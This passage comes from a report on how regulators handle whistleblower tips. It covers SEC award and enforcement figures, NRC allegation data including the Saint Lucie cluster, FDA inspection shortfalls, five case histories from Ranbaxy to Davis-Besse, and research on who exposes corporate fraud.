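Some published totals are larger because they cover more than whistleblowers. Orrick (2026), another law firm, cites a record 53,753 "tips, complaints, and referrals" for fiscal year 2025. That figure doesn't show that whistleblower tips doubled from the 24,980 received in 2024.

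### Awards lag behind enforcement

An award comes at the end of a long process. Suppose an accountant sends the SEC a tip in 2020 and the staff investigate for three years. The company settles in 2023, the accountant applies for an award within the 90 days allowed, and the SEC reviews the competing claims and makes its final decision in 2025. If the company pays in installments, some of the money arrives even later. The award counts toward the 2025 total, although the SEC decided to pursue the case five years earlier.

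The SEC's 2025 report does not give an average time from tip to award, but the accounts of the fund that pays whistleblowers show a lag between award and payment. The fund paid out about $170 million in fiscal year 2025, nearly three times what the SEC awarded that year, and the amount it still owed on awards fell by about $105 million. Most of the money whistleblowers received in 2025 therefore came from awards the SEC had granted in earlier years.

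Because of the lag, awards could recover in 2026 even as enforcement fell sharply. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, 113 of them follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar or suspend people from the securities business after an earlier conviction or court order (SEC, 2026). Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* puts the drop from the previous year at 22%. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in penalties, illegal profits and interest.

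These orders limit what future whistleblowers can earn. Even if every case came from a tip and the SEC collected the full $1.095 billion, awards at the 30% maximum would total about $329 million. The actual limit is probably well below that, partly because a court treated $235 million of the total as already satisfied in a separate case. The SEC's 2026 cases therefore cannot produce as much in awards as the $600 million reached in 2023.

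Randall (2026) reported in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* that actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal year 2026. This matters more here than the overall decline, because public companies are the ones that file regular financial reports with the SEC. An insider who knows that such a report is false now has less reason to expect a case, and there is no award without a case.

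SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called case counts important measures of activity but "not the only or most telling measures". WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) adds that SEC leaders see the year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities. Atkins's argument has some merit, since one case against a large accounting fraud can protect more investors than 50 cases about late paperwork. But the SEC's priorities also include violations that compromise financial reporting, and a 71% drop is hard to reconcile with that unless such violations have also fallen sharply.

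### Who sorts the tips at the SEC

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues that the SEC has too few people to read its tips and relies on private lawyers to do much of the sorting. According to his *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), the SEC received an average of 49 tips every workday in 2021. It had a few dozen staff to sift through them, according to the University of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022).

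Whistleblowers' lawyers usually earn a share of any award and nothing if there isn't one, so they have good reason to turn away weak cases and prepare strong ones carefully. SEC staff can then save time by looking first at tips from experienced lawyers.

Platt objects that this hands a public function to people nobody supervises. A small group of well-connected lawyers dominates the program, and he found that about a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the agency. According to City Journal, he also worries that lawyers can make mediocre tips look better than they are, or send in many tips in the hope that one pays off.

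In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Platt points to a $14 million award to the short-seller Carson Block. Bloomberg had reported that SEC staff thought Block didn't qualify. His lawyer was a former SEC official who, by Platt's count, had dominated the program for a decade. This is suggestive, but it is a single case, and the commissioners can disagree with their staff.

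The quarter of award money that went to former officials' clients also has more than one possible explanation. Former officials may get special treatment, or they may know what makes a good case and choose clients who have one. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how the SEC handled similar tips from different lawyers, which is impossible while the tips stay secret.

Defenders of the SEC's program tend to emphasize its value for money. Schneier on Security's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement*, which is otherwise critical, describes the program as appealing because it alerts the SEC to violations it might otherwise miss, needs no additional staff, and costs the government little, since awards come out of fines. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, saw "reason for cautious optimism" in the 2025 figures, according to Phillips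 and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). McKessy is now a partner at that firm and represents whistleblowers, so he knows the program unusually well but also has a financial interest in it. He was commenting on the annual report and did not address Platt's criticism.

The claim that tips need no extra staff is the weak part of this defense. Tips are useful only if someone has time to read them, and the SEC received about 108 per working day in 2025, or about 60 excluding those from the two prolific senders. Screening by lawyers helps, but it can leave out accurate tips about conduct that would lead only to a small fine.

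Platt is most convincing on secrecy. According to *Transparency for thee, not for me* (2023), he called the SEC's report on fiscal year 2022 the least transparent in the agency's history in a follow-up paper. The seven-page report for fiscal year 2025 omits the number of tips that led to an investigation. The SEC could publish that number without identifying anyone, and it would show better than any award total whether the sorting works. Platt wants to reform the program and regulate the lawyers, as The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers' Role in Whistleblower Programs* explains. City Journal goes further and concludes that the program has done more harm than good, but secrecy about the sorting makes that claim as hard to establish as its opposite.

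### What people report to the NRC

The NRC receives far fewer tips and publishes more about their outcomes. It received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The number had been falling since 2015 but began to rise in 2021, reaching 268 in 2023 before dropping slightly to 261 in 2024.

Some of these allegations came from company managers or NRC staff rather than from workers who bypassed their managers. The NRC logs an allegation when a company's managers report that they suspect an employee of deliberately breaking NRC rules, or when one of the agency's own staff suspects deliberate wrongdoing. In 2024, companies reported 48% of all wrongdoing concerns.

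Wrongdoing was the most common subject that year if the total includes falsified records and counterfeit parts. When the NRC counted those separately, the largest category was discrimination, its word for retaliation. The "chilling effect" came next, meaning that something has made people feel they should not raise safety concerns. The NRC calls this a chilled work environment when it affects a whole group of workers. Two of the three main subjects are therefore about how companies treat people who speak up, and only indirectly about equipment or paperwork.

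Over the five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about nuclear materials. It does not explain the gap, but one possible reason is that many materials cases are easy to check, such as a consumer's complaint about a radioactive gunsight for sale online. The reactor figure was 18% in 2024, its lowest in the period.

The NRC also publishes tables for individual plants. The counts for operating plants in *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* add up to 30 substantiated allegations received in 2022, 50 in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 24 in 2025, as of May 2026. The recent numbers may still rise, because about 80 allegations at these plants were still open in June 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

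The tables also show that the count depends strongly on the number of people at a site. While workers were building two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, people on site made 38 allegations in 2021 and 28 in 2022. In 2023, when the second reactor began operating, they made five. The number most likely fell because most of the construction workers had left.

It is harder to find out how often an allegation led the NRC to act against a company. The June 2026 edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists only three reactor allegations since January 2022 that prompted a violation, an order or a similar step. A November 2024 edition lists seven since 2020 at the River Bend plant alone. The agency has probably changed how it counts, and neither table is a sound basis for calculating a success rate.

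### The cluster at Saint Lucie

Saint Lucie is a nuclear plant in Florida with two reactors. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows five allegations there in 2022, four in 2023 and 21 in 2024. All but one of the 21 came from employees, contractors or anonymous sources, whom the NRC assumes to be on site.

The NRC looks more closely at a plant with two reactors if allegations from people on site exceed three times the national median. The median in 2024 was three, so the threshold was nine. Saint Lucie was far above it. People there raised ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about retaliation, and five about the corrective action program, the system a plant uses to record and fix problems.

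During an inspection that ended in June 2024, NRC staff interviewed 12 people from the engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection departments. These employees felt free to raise concerns, although most hesitated to use the company's internal program for doing so. A safety culture specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors. These interviews showed that senior managers had created a chilled work environment and that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers.

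The NRC would have missed the problem if it had interviewed only the first 12 people. Many of the allegations concerned operations, which was the part of the plant where the problem lay. A chilled control room also makes a plant's filings less reliable, although these allegations did not expose a false one. When operators keep a fault to themselves, it stays out of the plant's records and managers don't hear about it, so the company can't report it to the NRC.

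By May 2026 the NRC had substantiated seven of the 21 allegations. Those seven were nearly a third of all the 2024 allegations from operating plants that it had substantiated. It did not substantiate any of the six retaliation concerns, and a third of the people who raised them decided not to pursue them. Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025, when they interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems.

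The number of allegations at Saint Lucie fell to three in 2025, with two more in the first half of 2026. The count alone cannot show whether managers had changed their behavior or workers had given up on the NRC, but the follow-up interviews make the first explanation more likely.

A cluster of allegations can also be a false alarm, at least about the work environment. Allegations from people at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois rose from three in 2023 to 11 in 2024. The NRC interviewed 179 people there and concluded that they were comfortable raising concerns. One anonymous source had alleged a chilled work environment, but the tip was too vague for the NRC to evaluate. The agency was still right to investigate, because before the interviews the two plants appeared to have much the same problem.

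### The FDA's shortage of inspectors

The number of tips the FDA gets about clinical research is harder to determine, because most of the 600 to 800 referrals its drug center receives each year are required reports from ethics boards.

The FDA's clinical research inspections began falling before the pandemic, according to yearly counts from GAO. They fell from 976 in fiscal year 2017 to 891 in 2019, 541 in 2020 and 477 in 2021, then rose to 537 in 2022. By March 1, 2023, five months into the next fiscal year and the last date in GAO's data, the FDA had completed 306. At that pace it would have reached about 730 for the year, which suggests that part of the fall was temporary.

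The shortage of inspectors may last longer. FDA officials and inspectors said low pay and heavy travel made it hard to recruit and keep people. The agency has raised pay and helped with student loans, and it recently made progress with hiring, but experienced staff kept leaving. The FDA had not formally evaluated whether its efforts were working, so GAO recommended that it do so. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed.

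If for-cause inspections kept their long-run share of about 13%, the FDA carried out about 70 in 2022, down from about 127 in 2017. The FDA may have cut for-cause inspections less than other kinds, in which case the fall was smaller. Still, 70 inspections is far fewer than 600 to 800 referrals, although many referrals probably don't need one.

The FDA has made up for some of the lost visits with remote assessments, in which staff may review documents without going to the site. These assessments are useful for many purposes but are a poor way to check a tip that a clinic invented patient records, because the clinic can send the invented records.

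### What these records cannot show

None of these figures measure how much wrongdoing goes undetected. Suppose 100 companies file misleading accounts one year and tips expose 10 of them. The next year, tips expose 20. Insiders may have become twice as willing to report, or the number of companies filing misleading accounts may have doubled while insiders' willingness stayed the same. The program's records would look the same in both cases.

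The records also don't show what a regulator would have found without the tip. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC awarded about $2 million to a person whose information caused it to open an investigation. Joint whistleblowers shared about $12 million for information and help that expanded the scope of an investigation. Both awards count toward the same total. Without the whistleblowers, the SEC might have missed the first case and brought a narrower version of the second. At Saint Lucie, the resident inspectors might eventually have noticed the trouble in operations by themselves.

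Finally, a confirmed tip may have nothing to do with a submission. The SEC can pay an award for a tip about market manipulation even if every company involved filed accurate accounts. The NRC can substantiate an allegation that a manager intimidated his staff.

The closest thing to a count of misleading submissions is the number of investigations the NRC's Office of Investigations opens into suspected material false statements. The *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists six in fiscal year 2021, 13 in 2022, 10 in 2023, seven in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The office doesn't report how many began with a tip or how many it substantiated.

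Its case summaries show why both numbers would matter. In one case, investigators looked into claims that trainee reactor operators had signed for watches they never completed. They found widespread confusion about the rules but not enough evidence of deliberate falsification. In another, they confirmed that a radiation safety officer had deliberately failed to keep records of his facility's yearly coordination with the local police. That investigation began when NRC inspectors noticed inconsistencies in the facility's documents.

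## Case histories: what insiders knew and filings left out

Five well-documented cases show what a good tip contains and how staff check one, which the agencies' annual totals don't. Insiders' reports led slowly to action against the drug maker Ranbaxy and the Millstone nuclear plant. The SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm several times after detailed warnings and missed the fraud each time. The FDA received a complaint about three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial and did not inspect them. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, no tip corrected the plant's misleading statements, and workers found the damage by accident.

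### Ranbaxy's stability tests

Ranbaxy was an Indian company that sold generic drugs in the United States. Generic drug makers have to show the FDA, among other things, that their tablets keep their strength until the expiry date. They store samples under controlled conditions, test them at set intervals, such as every three months, and report the results. An FDA reviewer sees a table of dates and measurements, which looks the same whether or not anyone ran the tests on those dates.

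In 2004, Dinesh Thakur, Ranbaxy's director of project and information management, investigated the data behind the company's approved and pending drug applications. He found systemic fraud, according to Citeline's *Blowing The Whistle On Ranbaxy*, which summarizes the complaint he later filed in court. His position let him compare the company's filings for many drugs with the records behind them, while a chemist might have known only that one test was false. He left Ranbaxy in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

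In February 2006 FDA inspectors went to one of the factories he had worked with, at Paonta Sahib in northern India. Invented test dates are fairly easy to catch on site, because laboratory notebooks, instruments and storage logs carry dates of their own. Ranbaxy eventually admitted that it had run some stability tests weeks or months later than it had told the FDA. It had also run some tests within days of each other that should have been months apart. A law firm's summary, *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, adds that the company went on distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug had failed a stability test. (The initials stand for current good manufacturing practice, the FDA's rules for drug factories.)

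The penalties took much longer than the inspection. The FDA issued an import alert about Ranbaxy's products in 2008 (Gaffney, 2013, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*), which let officials hold shipments at the border. In 2009 the agency applied its fraud policy to Paonta Sahib and stopped reviewing applications that relied on the factory's data. The company accepted a court-supervised injunction in 2012.

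In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for knowingly making material false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Takeaways from Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013). Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million settled civil claims. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) reports the company's response that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated fully with investigators.

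Thakur had filed a qui tam suit in 2007, and the court unsealed it on the day of the plea. His share was about $48.6 million, or 21% of what the federal government received from the civil settlement. He could claim it because public health programs had paid for the drugs. As *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* explains, Ranbaxy had caused false claims to Medicare and Medicaid by selling drugs that did not match the formulation the FDA had approved.

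Ranbaxy is the clearest success of the five cases, but the import alert came about three years after the tip, and the guilty plea nearly eight. Prosecutors need time to prove a crime, but the FDA needed much less proof to stop imports. In the meantime, patients were taking drugs whose quality nobody could vouch for.

### Millstone's spent fuel pool

Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, shut down about every 18 months to refuel. Workers moved used fuel from the reactor into the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water with a cooling system. The plant's safety analysis report, part of the basis for its license, described moving a third of the fuel as normal and assumed that the fuel would first cool inside the reactor for a set time. But operators routinely moved all of the fuel, sometimes long before that time had passed.

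George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, discovered the discrepancy in March 1992 while ordering a part for the pool's cooling system. He checked the safety report to see how much heat the system had to remove. According to a 1996 Time magazine cover story, the report had no heat calculation for what the plant was actually doing. By Galatis's account, the pool was taking in almost three times the heat that anyone had analyzed.

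Galatis spent two years trying to get the company to act. His supervisors denied there was a problem. Northeast hired two consulting firms, and both agreed with him. It then brought in a retired NRC official, who questioned Galatis for four hours about his motives, read the technical reports and agreed with him too. The company had a financial reason to hesitate. Moving hot fuel early saved about two weeks per refueling, and replacement power cost $500,000 a day, so each shutdown was around $7 million cheaper.

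Galatis went to the NRC in April 1994. After waiting months, he sent the agency a letter listing 16 problems. Another four months passed before he heard from an investigator, who then discussed his allegations with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called inadvertent.

In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's license, which brought the dispute into the newspapers. At a citizens' group meeting, a mechanic who had left Millstone two years earlier told Galatis that crews had sometimes opened the reactor so soon after shutdown that the heat melted his plastic boots. Galatis realized the operators' logs would show whether this was true. He requested the microfiche from the company's document room and found that workers had moved fuel as early as 65 hours after shutdown, though the required wait was 250 hours. A regulator would have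 found the mechanic's story hard to verify, but anyone with access to the logs could check the hours.

The NRC already knew about part of this. Its internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated and titled its December 1995 report *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*. NRC Chairman Shirley Jackson summarized the findings in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman. Regional staff had known that the plant moved all its fuel but told the watchdog they had not realized this was inconsistent with the safety report. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to evaluate the practice. The watchdog found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to cover anything up.

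According to a letter to Jackson from Representative Sam Gejdenson, which the NRC placed in its public files, the inspectors often assumed that the license allowed the practice because they had seen it at other plants, and nobody had briefed them on this plant's documents. The NRC already knew what the plant was doing. Galatis contributed the comparison between the practice and the documents, which inspectors with years on site had failed to make.

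Northeast assigned 100 engineers to review the plant, and they found more than 5,000 items to deal with before it could restart. The NRC checked refueling at all 110 US reactors and concluded that 15 reactors at nine sites may also have departed from their license commitments (NRC, 1996). In December 1997 it fined Northeast $2.1 million for many violations at Millstone's three reactors. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) reports that, after modifications in 1978 and 1988, a cooling pipe for the same pool lacked the small holes its design required, and the company did not notice until August 1995.

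The fine was tiny compared with the cost of the shutdown, which Christianity Today reported in 2000 as at least $1 billion. Unit 1 never reopened, and the other two reactors were out of service for years.

The NRC disagreed with Galatis on one major point. In *Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (1999), it decided that routinely moving all the fuel was not a violation. The safety report called such a move "abnormal", but the NRC did not read this as a promise to do it rarely, and Northeast had openly described the practice to agency staff in 1988. The NRC also concluded that all the fuel could be unloaded safely. But it confirmed that Northeast had moved fuel before the required delay had passed without the proper analysis, had used unapproved cooling arrangements, and had twice given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about the timing. It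 attributed these violations to careless disregard but imposed no further fine, because the company had already addressed the causes.

The NRC had an interest in that conclusion, since punishing a practice its own staff had known about for years would have been awkward. But its reasoning holds up fairly well. Most US plants moved all their fuel, and the NRC thought this could make work inside the empty reactor safer. Galatis had shown that nobody had done the analysis, but he hadn't proved that the pool would have boiled. His tip was still very valuable, because the submissions were inaccurate and the engineering had been neglected.

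Galatis told Time that he would not blow the whistle again. Colleagues had avoided him and his performance rating had fallen. He accepted a severance agreement in 1996 and later trained as a pastor. The NRC found that Millstone had discriminated against other employees who raised concerns, and it fined the company three times for this between 1993 and 1997.

### Madoff's missing trades

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a fund pays old investors with new investors' money. His customers' statements showed steady profits from stock and options trades he had not made. In January 2008 the form he filed with the SEC listed 23 clients and about $17 billion in assets. The scheme collapsed that December. According to Reuters' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009), the scheme totaled $65 billion.

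Harry Markopolos was an outsider who worked for a rival investment firm in Boston. In late 1999, the firm asked him to work out how Madoff made his money so that it could offer something similar. Markopolos writes in *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that he needed four hours to prove mathematically that Madoff was a fraud. The returns hardly moved when the stock market fell, although Madoff claimed to own a basket of large stocks. The strategy would also have required more stock-index options than existed on the exchange where they traded.

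Markopolos sent the SEC's Boston office an eight-page document in May 2000, then a longer version in 2001 and another in 2005 that described about 30 warning signs. He had no internal records, and by 2001 he was allowing that Madoff might simply be talented or lucky, according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). Still, he gave the SEC a claim it could test. If Madoff was trading, the brokers and banks on the other side would have matching records, and the clearing house that holds shares for brokers would show the shares in his account.

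The SEC acted on warnings about Madoff from Markopolos and others, conducting three examinations and two investigations between 1992 and 2008, according to findings by its inspector general, David Kotz, reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. None established whether the trades existed. Kotz wrote that the SEC never took the "necessary, but basic, steps" to find out whether Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Staff caught him in lies and failed to follow up. They asked him about his trading and largely relied on his answers, although a request to the clearing house would have shown whether the trades existed.

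Kotz gives several explanations for this. A lawyer who had recently left law school did most of the work on the investigation that followed the 2005 submission. She had been at the SEC for 19 months when she got the assignment, had never led an investigation and had little experience of brokers, according to Benefits Canada. Her colleagues were skeptical of Markopolos almost from the start, partly because he was a competitor and not an insider. Emails and notes from the period also show that some SEC staff were passing around the argument that Madoff's results were impossible, but they didn't check it.

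Kotz found no evidence that improper ties, including one SEC official's relationship with Madoff's niece, affected the agency's work (Insurance Journal, 2009). His evidence was fairly thorough. In Senate testimony, Kotz (2009) described collecting all emails that mentioned Madoff from the SEC's headquarters and its New York and Boston offices over almost ten years. Emails can't rule out corruption arranged in person, but inexperience and misplaced trust explain the failure well enough without it.

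Madoff received a 150-year prison sentence in 2009. The SEC paid Markopolos nothing, because at the time it could pay only for tips about insider trading. The SEC increased supervision by senior lawyers and its use of subpoenas, and Congress created the current award program in 2010. Awards would not have fixed the main problem, since Markopolos had already reported three times without one.

### Ventavia's vaccine trial sites

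Ventavia Research Group, a Texas contractor, ran three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Pfizer's submission to the FDA combined the results from all the sites. Brook Jackson, a regional director at Ventavia, complained to the FDA in September 2020, about two weeks after starting the job. She reported that data had been falsified, that patients could have learned whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo, and that poorly trained staff were slow to follow up on side effects. Ventavia fired her the same day.

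The FDA did not inspect Ventavia's three sites. Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (2022), a summary of an investigation in the medical journal The BMJ, states that the agency inspected nine of the 153 sites before it licensed the vaccine. If it had chosen those nine at random, it would have had about a 17% chance of visiting at least one of Ventavia's, but the complaint gave it a reason to select them deliberately.

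The pandemic is only part of the explanation. The FDA had limited itself to critical inspections between March and July 2020, but Jackson complained in September. The agency had 89 inspectors for this kind of work when The BMJ asked in 2022, and a vaccine that millions of people would soon take was an obvious priority. Jill Fisher, a professor of social medicine at the University of North Carolina, told the journal that the FDA should at least inspect sites that are the subject of complaints. David Gortler, a former FDA adviser, disagreed that the agency lacked money and argued that it could have hired contractors.

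The FDA answered that it takes trial oversight seriously and had adapted to travel restrictions, for instance by drafting guidance on remote assessments. It has also said it has full confidence in the data behind the vaccine's approval. Pfizer has said that it investigated the allegations in 2020, corrected problems where necessary and found nothing that would invalidate the trial's data.

Pfizer's answer may well be correct, but it came from the company's inquiry into its own contractor. No independent party has publicly established what happened at the three sites. Ventavia ran about 2% of the trial's sites, and even if all of Jackson's allegations are true, they are evidence about the quality of those sites' records, not about whether the vaccine worked.

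Jackson filed a qui tam suit against Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon, another contractor, in January 2021. The Justice Department declined to take it over. In March 2023, the district judge dismissed her claims in Truncale (2023), *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. After she filed an amended complaint, the government intervened to have the case dismissed. The judge granted the request in August 2024, a ruling that the law professor Dorit Reiss discusses in Reiss (2024), *Court dismisses Brook Jackson COVID vaccine research lawsuit*.

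The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision on November 13, 2026. The government had argued that the suit lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would impose heavy demands for documents. The court held in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) that the judge had acted well within his discretion, because the claims belong to the government even when a whistleblower brings the suit. Jackson can still ask the full court or the Supreme Court to take the case.

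She also lost her claim that Ventavia had illegally retaliated against her. Reiss (2026) explains in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld* that the court concluded she had neither alleged activity the False Claims Act protects, which concerns fraud against the government, nor shown that her employer knew of any. Complaining to the FDA that a clinic is breaking trial rules is apparently not enough. A nurse or site manager would be unlikely to know that distinction before complaining.

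None of these courts held a trial on what happened at the sites, so the dismissals don't show whether Jackson was right, and neither does the lack of an inspection.

### Davis-Besse's reactor head

The lid of a pressurized-water reactor, called the reactor vessel head, is a thick steel dome with dozens of tubes running through it. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat into the steel if a tube cracks and the water leaks out. In 2001 the NRC told the owners of such reactors to inspect the tubes by December 31. The operator of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, wanted to keep the reactor running past that date.

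FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company told the NRC that its earlier inspections had been good enough to justify the delay. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors charged two employees and a contractor with lying about inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. They allegedly wrote that engineers could inspect parts of the head that were out of reach, and that the engineers had completed boric acid checks when they had not. Two of the men also allegedly gave the NRC photographs with captions that wrongly suggested good conditions for a visual inspection.

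NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant by the end of 2001, but they accepted a compromise date in February 2002. On March 5, after the shutdown, maintenance workers found a football-sized hole in the reactor head. Acid had eaten through the structural steel and left only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the water. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports that Martin Virgilio, a senior NRC official, later said the hole had threatened the public, although he believed the plant's safety systems would have averted a disaster.

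Some people at the plant knew enough to tip off regulators, but no tip had stopped it from running. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC between September 3 and November 28, 2001. During those 12 weeks, the NRC was deciding whether to let the plant run, and a worker who knew how little of the reactor head the engineers had been able to see could have told the agency. Inspectors could have checked the claim against the plant's own photographs and videotapes.

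The plant's internal records would not necessarily have alerted other employees. The engineer responsible for the head recorded in 2000 that it was clean and undamaged, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry* (2006). A colleague who relied on that entry would have had nothing to report, and the entry misled anyone in the company who used it to prepare a filing.

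There was no whistleblower in the FirstEnergy case. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then, but only $450,000 of that was for misleading the agency about the cleaning and inspection of the head. FirstEnergy paid another $28 million to settle with the Justice Department. A jury convicted David Geisen, a former manager, of concealing information and making false statements, and a judge sentenced him to four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

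### Where each case went wrong

The five cases broke down at different points in the chain of knowing, reporting, acting and confirming.

| Case | Evidence the source could offer | Time from first tip to official finding | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | Internal data on many drugs | Six months to an inspection, almost eight years to a guilty plea | Nothing completely, but action was slow |
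| Millstone | Safety reports, consultants' reports and operators' logs | 20 months to the watchdog's report, five years to a notice of violation | Acting: the NRC took more than a year to respond seriously |
| Madoff | Analysis of public information | None; the scheme collapsed after more than eight years | Confirming: the SEC investigated but did not check the trades |
| Ventavia | Firsthand observation and internal documents | None | Acting: the FDA did not inspect |
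| Davis-Besse | No source came forward | No tip | Reporting: people who knew did not tell the NRC |

Documents clearly helped Thakur and Galatis because a regulator could compare two records, such as a reported test date and a notebook, without deciding whom to believe. Galatis's evidence also became stronger over time, partly because the delay gave him a chance to find the logs, but most whistleblowers will not have three years and access to the company's document room.

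Documents were not decisive in these cases. Jackson had internal papers and photographs, which she later gave to The BMJ, but they made no visible difference to what the FDA did. Markopolos had nothing from inside the firm, yet his claim was probably the easiest of all to test. The SEC could have asked the clearing house about Madoff's account without visiting his office, alerting him or identifying Markopolos. A tip that names a simple outside check can be more useful than internal papers that take months to read, provided the regulator makes the check.

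The cases probably understate how often insiders stay silent. In four of the five, someone reported and the failure came afterwards, at the agency. Such cases are easier to discover because the complaint stays in the files for a journalist or an inspector general to find later. Misconduct that nobody reports usually stays hidden unless something breaks, as it did at Davis-Besse, the fifth case, when acid made a hole in a steel dome.

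### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

Tips worked in about half of these cases, but we can't estimate from them how often tips work in general, because people remember cases for reasons connected to how they turned out.

Suppose regulators receive 1,000 accurate tips and confirm 300 of them, a success rate of 30%. If one in ten confirmed tips becomes famous because it leads to a large settlement, there are 30 famous successes. If one in 100 of the 700 unconfirmed tips becomes famous because a disaster later proves the whistleblower right, there are seven famous failures. A researcher who studied only these 37 famous cases would find a success rate of 81%.

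The bias can also run the other way. If reporters prefer stories about negligent officials, perhaps 2% of the successes and 3% of the failures become famous. The list then has six successes and 21 failures, a success rate of 22%. The regulators' performance is the same in both examples. Nobody knows the real chances that a success or a failure becomes famous, so nobody can correct for the bias.

Inaccurate tips are missing too. If an engineer reports a fault and inspectors find that the equipment works, the case rarely gets publicity. Yet investigating such tips takes regulators time, and they can't tell in advance which tips are wrong. The SEC staff who read the 2005 submission saw one of many complaints, made by a competitor against a respected Wall Street figure. They should have checked it anyway, because the check would have taken little effort. It is hard to say how many equally confident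 accusations would have turned out to be wrong.

Whether a tip is classed as accurate depends partly on luck. Madoff's scheme failed when the financial crisis led customers to ask for more money than he had. If the crisis had come five years later, a researcher listing cases in 2010 would have found that the SEC had investigated Markopolos's claims about Madoff and closed the matter, and would probably have counted them as a false alarm.

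## Statistical studies of detection and deterrence

Famous cases are a skewed sample, so researchers have looked for better evidence. Some have collected every exposed fraud of a certain kind, including obscure ones. Others have compared companies before and after a whistleblower law took effect. Nearly all of this work concerns financial fraud, probably because listed companies publish annual accounts in a standard form.

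### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; journal version 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, because law firms sue almost automatically when a share price collapses. They dropped small and foreign companies, cases that judges dismissed and settlements below $3 million, which often indicate a weak case. That left 216 cases. The companies settled, almost always without admitting anything, so some of the alleged frauds may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

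The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set events in motion, and they credited only that person or organization. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the Enron whistleblower. In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's leadership brought the problem to light.

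| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Employees rank first in the count, by a narrow margin. The count may understate their role, because a journalist or short seller could have had a secret tip from an employee. It also includes employees who went to a newspaper or filed a lawsuit, so it doesn't measure only tips to regulators. One of the employee cases is Northeast Utilities, the owner of Millstone, where a dispute about safety became a matter for shareholders.

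In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the money that health care employees can often seek through qui tam suits. Three of the whistleblowers in the sample had already collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

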